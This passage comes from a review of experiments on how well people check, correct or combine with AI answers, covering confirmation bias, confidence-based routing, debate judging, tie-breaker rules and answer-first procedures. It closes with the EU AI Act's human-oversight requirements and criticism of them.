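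People who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding drop in accuracy on the questions it got right. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. In the planned comparison, the improvement in overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The arguments also made people's stated probabilities worse. Their average Brier score was 0.376, against 0.329 for people who had not read the arguments. (Always answering 50% would normally score 0.25, so these figures probably sum the errors for both options, which would double them.) People who had not read the arguments were more confident in the assistant, and that confidence was usually justified. Reading a case for each side seems to have made people more hesitant, even about the assistant's right answers.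 With a less accurate assistant, the same hesitation might have improved their scores.

### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

People in the first experiment had only a few minutes per question and nothing to check the assistant against. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, again on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read a step-by-step answer by GPT-4 and gave a second estimate. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They could not use AI in their research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

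Some participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into, each with a note on its importance. For example, for the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that differed between the options. A separate group of ten people did the research without AI.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
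| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research without AI | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |

Twenty minutes of research per question did not make people more accurate than the answers they were checking, and the suggested questions did not help. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

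The spread of scores may be more informative than the averages. If everyone had copied GPT-4, everyone would have scored 75%. People who saw only its answer came close to that, with a standard deviation of about two questions out of 48. Among the ten people without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have raised the scores of weaker participants and lowered those of stronger ones. But the ten were recruited separately, not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation.

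Searching the web raised the log-odds that people gave to the right answer by about 0.8 on average. But when GPT-4 was wrong, reading its answer made people more confident in that answer, and searching the web then made them more confident still. The paper shows this second increase in a chart but doesn't give its size. The increase appeared in both rounds of the experiment, including the second, when participants earned an extra $15 for every right answer.

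Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe. Participants' notes support this explanation. For example, one person found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. A wrong answer to a legal question can contain many true statements about the law, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find plenty of information that agrees with the answer.

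Reviewers can be right to become more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A reviewer who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should move up to 81%, even though some of these answers will be wrong. If the search exposes an error, their confidence should fall to zero. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%.

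More generally, if people judge the strength of their evidence correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers should fall as they learn more. Participants' confidence rose instead, which is good evidence that they misjudged what they found. They may have favoured supporting evidence, as the researchers think, or overestimated how likely a 20-minute search was to reveal a mistake. There were also only 12 wrong answers, and the web may have been unusually misleading on some of them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having some people research the same questions with a proposed answer that they believed was a random guess.

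### What people already knew

These results are less favourable than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model were more accurate than either people alone or the model alone. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects in one task and, in the other, questions about long stories they did not have time to read in full. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

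Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a pattern that does not fit this explanation well. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. With this strategy, a person and a model can score higher together than either would alone, even if the person never detects an error in an unfamiliar answer. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and would guess the others, while the model is right 60% of the time on both the known and unknown questions. The person alone would score 40% and the model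 60%, but the strategy would score 68%. All of the gain over the model comes from questions the person could have answered unaided. If the model's accuracy rose to 95%, the strategy would add only one point, and if the model correctly answered every question the person knew, it would add nothing.

The number of messages is only indirect evidence. People probably ask more about harder questions and get them wrong more often, so longer conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The strategy also can't explain the success on the story questions, since participants could not have known the answers beforehand. On those questions, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. The reanalysis therefore weakens the 2022 result as evidence that people can check answers they don't understand, but it does not show that cross-examination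 is useless.

### When the AI is unsure, people often are too

If people can't reliably correct an AI assistant, an organisation might send them only the questions they are likely to answer better than the assistant. Jain and colleagues found that this routing gave a small gain in fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried it on 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 members of the public and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the questions.

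The researchers left out one source of questions on which the AI was almost always right, and used part of the rest to set the routing rules. On the remaining 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people and 43.5% for individuals.

The AI was wrong and the people's vote was right on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing between the two could have raised accuracy to about 78%. Xu and colleagues' best rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. One of these rules used people's answer only if the AI's confidence was low and people's confidence was high. The study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive, so it can't show whether routing helped.

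If an AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it is no more likely to be wrong on the questions it sends to people than on the rest. With these averages, sending people 100 questions would then produce about 19 fewer right answers than leaving them to the AI. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

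The AI's confidence was somewhat informative overall. After recalibration, it had a Brier score of 0.174 (lower is better), compared with 0.214 for a constant 69%. The table shows in more detail where it failed, using the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence relative to others from the same source. The last column gives the majority vote of people working without help.

| Task | AI, all questions | AI, low-confidence questions | People, low-confidence questions |
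|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 87% | 30% | 45% |
| Questions on long texts | 81% | 63% | 38% |
| Graduate-level science | 68% | 33% | 50% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 62% | 26% | 28% |
| Very hard academic questions | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Detecting deception | 73% | 82% | 53% |
| All | 69% | 38% | 35% |

Routing failed for different reasons in different rows. On the deception tasks, the AI was right on 14 of the 17 questions it was least sure about, so its low confidence did not indicate an error. On the academic questions and most of the puzzles, low confidence did indicate an error, but people didn't know the answers either, so even a perfect warning of the AI's mistakes would have helped little. Routing has to send people the questions they answer better than the AI does, which are not the same as the questions on which the AI is weak.

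Looking up facts is the clearest exception, and it is close to the task on which Jain and colleagues found a gain. Routing raised accuracy on those questions from 86.7% to 88.3%. Most rows cover fewer than 21 low-confidence questions, so the individual percentages are rough.

### Showing the two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's answers on the low-confidence questions by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, a gain of four questions.

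Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant. If it was real, it would account for about a third of the overall gain, because the AI was wrong on most of these questions. The rest of the gain came from people adopting the AI's correct answers, which can't make the pair more accurate than the AI alone.

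The researchers interpret this difference as over-reliance, which may be too harsh, because people did no worse with the suggestions than without them when the AI was wrong. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing a single verdict with its reasoning made people considerably worse when the AI was wrong. A second answer may help people avoid the error when the first is wrong. But Xu and colleagues noticed that participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

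In another test, the AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This helped with looking up facts, but on the deception tasks none of the 17 final answers was right. The AI had divided up the surface content of the conversations instead of the question of deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, people could end up checking the gardening advice, and nobody considered whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

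All the participants were members of the public, and experts might have done much better, especially on the science questions. Xu and colleagues also tested only one AI model, so other models' confidence might have been a better guide.

### Judging a debate

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Supporters of debate hope that false claims will be harder to defend than to expose, so that judges can reach right answers that they couldn't have worked out themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best evidence for this so far.

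The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then lost interest. Participants chose the statement they believed and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Another group talked to a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for the statement the researchers had assigned to it.

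| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

The debate significantly improved people's accuracy, while the single adviser made them more confident but no more accurate. Similarly, people in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment started from a case for one answer and became surer of it whether or not it was right.

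A final score of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. Participants had started below 50%, partly because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half held a false general belief about the subject, such as the belief that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. If the debate had only made everyone forget their first answer and guess, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points.

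The debates do seem to have helped people tell true claims from false ones on subjects they knew little about. After the debates, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right statement abandoned it. Random switching would be unlikely to produce such a large difference. With the single adviser, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. These results are evidence against the view that non-experts can only defer.

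People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Carro and colleagues combined these participants with others who had read a debate before a group discussion. Overall, 61% of their answers were right, compared with 74% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When the researchers grouped the answers in threes and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion between the participants did not improve accuracy further.

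The experiment does not show that judging a debate is better than deferring to a good assistant. The single adviser was assigned a side, so copying it should have been right only about half the time. An adviser that chose its own side would probably have done far better. The researchers don't report how Claude Opus 4.5 would have answered, but they tested several other leading models as judges on the same pairs. When they weren't told to hold a particular belief, these models were right 84% to 93% of the time before reading a debate. Someone who copied one of them would have been far more accurate than the people who judged debates.

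Debate is meant to help people supervise an AI when simply accepting its answers would be unsafe. But these debates may have been unusually favourable to the truth. The copy that had to defend the false statement could probably have identified it as false, and may have argued less convincingly than a model that would itself have judged the statement true. If neither copy can identify the right answer, the judge gets much less useful information. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, where the AI argued both sides of sentences on which it had low confidence, the debate did not help people.

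Debate had mixed effects when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Their larger AI judges already had most of the facts, so the arguments added less information and could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. That explanation fits Gemma 3 less well, since its accuracy fell the most even though it had fewer of the facts than the other models.

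When Recchia and colleagues published, they knew of no experiment in which people using any such method had done better than people advised by a leading model that chose its own side. Carro and colleagues did not test this either. A direct test would give one group a debate and another the model's own answer, on questions where the model is usually right but sometimes sincerely wrong. Researchers would then report separately how often each group caught the model's errors.

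## Ways of dividing the work between people and AI

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. Organisations can instead combine separate human and AI judgements by a fixed rule, leave some cases entirely to the AI, or change when and how people see the AI's advice.

### How well people do with AI advice on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

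| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but using only the better of the two would have worked better still. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was the better judge, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (last two rows).

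One study in the review tested people and an AI on two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People alone were right on 55% of the hotel reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they were right on 69% of the hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

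Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People's tendency to stick with their own view could produce the same pattern, because it reduces accuracy only a little when they are the better judge but much more when the AI is.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, but the kind of task did. A person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between set options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the difference was not significant (g = 0.19).

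Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached the same conclusion in a later review (2026, *AutoAnalysis*), for which AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, whereas the earlier review mostly covered older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

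The first figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The second comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers but remains significant. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work and didn't use independent raters.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with AI help and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a right answer, so most of the gap between GPT-5 alone and clinicians with AI help came from correct advice the clinicians didn't take.

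These averages mainly describe systems in which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to judge that approach. In the 2026 review, results were better where people and AI divided the work, but the comparison was exploratory and the studies also differed in other ways.

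### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Nobody has to evaluate the AI's advice. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI.

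The researchers used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they took every pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the rule would have decided. They compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

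The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. Berger and colleagues also compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations. The rule was clearly better than 11 of them, about equal to two and worse than three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

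The rule did better because it used more of the AI's correct answers. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers, who had not committed to an answer, sided with the AI 71% of the time.

However, the rule was worse at catching the AI's errors. People who disagreed with a wrong AI kept their own answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the earlier accounting, it therefore improves on advice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. On these figures, an organisation that wants people mainly to catch AI errors would do better with advice.

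The rule can also do worse than the AI alone. If each person is right with probability q, the AI is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, its accuracy is

q·p + q·(1 − p)·q + (1 − q)·p·q.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the rule is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI improves to 90%, the rule reaches only 86.8%. It beats the AI alone only if

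p / (1 − p) < (q / (1 − q))²,

which for these people means an AI that is right less than about 84.5% of the time. Beyond that point, two people who outvote the AI are more likely to be wrong than right.

The rule also takes more work, needing a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest using scarce experts as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. But the rule used up to half again as many human judgements as the advice arrangement, which may explain some of its advantage. It also wasn't tested in a live trial, where people might take less care with their own answers if they knew a colleague would settle any disagreement.

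### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for deciding which cases people should handle. They tested it on checking whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers then calibrated these estimates. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and were told after each statement whether they had been right.

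In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, so that copying it would have been no better than guessing, people were right about 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than if they had copied the AI.

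People who combined the AI's probability with their own evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, so these participants were giving it too little weight. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. The researchers estimated that this reduced accuracy only slightly. The main problem was that participants trusted their own information too much. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their view of the AI.

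The resulting policy lets the AI decide whenever it is more accurate than a person who can see its probability, and leaves the other cases to people. In this experiment, the AI would decide statements to which it assigned a probability below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues then tested this policy and several alternatives on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
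| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with only three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The policy was significantly more accurate than the AI alone or people who saw its probabilities for every statement. It also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, because people no longer looked at most statements. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they still looked at added almost nothing, since a figure near 50% gives little information.

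Earlier experiments with this kind of routing had mixed results, with a small gain in fact-checking and almost none across a wider range of tasks. The researchers here had an unusual advantage because they used the first stage to measure how well people did at each level of AI confidence before choosing the cut-offs. An organisation that guesses where people are better than the AI may choose poor cut-offs.

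As in the earlier routing experiments, nobody checks the AI's confident errors. That may be acceptable when all mistakes are about equally serious, as the researchers assumed, but not when a confident error could lead to a wrongful arrest.

People also add less accuracy when the AI is better. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the policy would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web access. That model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of statements, but it would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same sample. If people decided every statement after seeing the newer model's probability, accuracy would fall to about 83%.

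These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older model's. The database's labels are also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If people must make every decision, an organisation can still require them to record an answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to make them examine the case properly and form their own view, which they can weigh against bad advice.

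*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged whether defendants were guilty. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three cases. A simulated AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Across the two experiments, the AI's wrong assessments reduced people's accuracy more when people saw them before giving their own judgement than when they saw them afterwards.

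The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan officials use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest over-reliance but don't establish it, because the 3.2% covers all its ratings, and its low-risk ratings may be right much more often.

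Answering first also makes people resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who had to give a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This procedure could therefore be a poor fit for an organisation that relies on disagreements with the AI to trigger a second opinion.

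Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 American doctors, who worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Graders scored their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps.

| How doctors worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| With conventional resources, no AI | 75% |
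| Answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which was significant. This AI was usually right, so resisting it risked more errors than following it.

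The radiologists took no longer when they had to answer first. The doctors took 57 seconds longer per case, but this difference could have been due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant. But this analysis was unplanned, and all six came from the same group, so excluding them may have made the groups less comparable.

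In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that they influenced its analysis. To get two independent opinions, an organisation has to make sure that neither the person nor the AI sees the other's answer before giving their own.

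### Correcting the AI's confidence before anyone sees it

Li and colleagues recommended that developers correct an AI's confidence before displaying it. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-4o by sorting its raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its bin.

The correction needs a sample of cases with known answers, and it holds only for similar cases. The screening assistant described earlier gave its flags a 90% chance of being right, but only 15.5% were right because only 2% of cases had the condition. A developer could correct the displayed figure to 15.5%. If a clinic then used the assistant where 20% of patients had the condition, about 69% of the flags would be right, and the corrected figure would be far too low.

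Correcting an AI's probabilities on average can leave errors in particular groups. If a diagnostic model overestimates the probability of pneumonia only in patients over 80, applying the same correction to all patients will not remove the bias. The developer has to know about the affected group and have enough cases to correct it separately. A correction also cannot make the AI's confidence better at distinguishing its correct judgements from its wrong ones.

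Showing people calibrated probabilities also doesn't ensure that they use them well. Participants in the fact-checking experiment knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, and still did worse than the AI when it was confident. Calibration could not fix their overconfidence in their own judgements, but it does make the AI's probabilities safer to use as cut-offs for deciding which cases the AI should handle.

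### Reviewing debt cases with citations

In a recent experiment, people who saw an AI's recommendations became both faster and more accurate, and may have done slightly better than the AI alone (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). The experiment was about court cases in which a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond. The court can then rule for the company by default, but must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements.

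The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that searches the documents for relevant quotations and tables and confirms that they appear there. It then recommends a decision on whether each requirement is satisfied, with links to the highlighted passages. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students had the assistant and others did not.

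With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Accuracy was higher on all seven requirements, but the gain was statistically significant on only three.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
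| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Judgment requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students working with the assistant also scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The differences were one to three points and not statistically significant, but they suggest that students corrected some of the assistant's mistakes without rejecting many of its right answers. Students caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. This over-reliance affected few cases but appeared across the requirements.

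For the person being sued, overall accuracy matters less than whether the reviewer notices defects in the claim. Across the seven requirements, students alone caught about 67 of 89 defects, and those with the assistant caught about 75. Six of the eight extra catches came from the last requirement in the table. About nine in ten of the roughly 75 errors the assistant prevented were cases where students would otherwise have found fault with a valid claim.

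The task suited this kind of help because each case ran to about 55 pages, and checking a highlighted date is much quicker than finding it. With the citations, students had evidence as well as a verdict. Earlier fact-checking results suggest that evidence can help people without making them accept more wrong answers, but this experiment didn't test the citations separately from the recommendations.

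The students had a checklist, more time than court staff and no months-long backlog, so they may have checked the assistant more carefully than the staff would. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether reviewers keep checking once they are used to the assistant.

### What the law expects of human reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, the people responsible are meant to detect errors, discriminatory results and other risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 also requires systems to let reviewers stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the experiments with warnings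 described earlier had mixed results.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and law enforcement. The current version of the Act may therefore give a later date.

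Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, if the match comes from a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. EU or national law can exempt the police. Like Berger and colleagues' rule, this requirement involves more than one person, but both reviewers start from the AI's match. In the Florida case, a second officer who compared the same two photographs might well have made the same mistake as the first.

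Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that requiring it can make matters worse, because it gives governments a reason to adopt flawed systems and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

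The experiments support the first part of this argument for many tasks, though not all. The second part is about what institutions do, which accuracy experiments can't test. In-Mind describes related evidence from a growing number of studies, in which people felt more comfortable with AI decisions when a human was involved. That comfort is misplaced if the reviewer can't detect the AI's errors or has no power to change its decisions.

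In-Mind shares much of Green's concern and calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve", but defends human oversight that has a clear purpose. A reviewer may be able to explain a decision, hear an appeal or take responsibility for the result, even without making decisions more accurate on average. It also argues that oversight should be one of several safeguards, and that reviewers should have suitable training and working conditions.

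Reviewers sometimes catch serious errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare workers whose software displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the families, which gave them a basis for disagreeing.

Green proposes instead that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. Under that standard, an agency that presents its reviewers as a safeguard would need to measure how many of the AI's errors they catch, as well as their overall accuracy.
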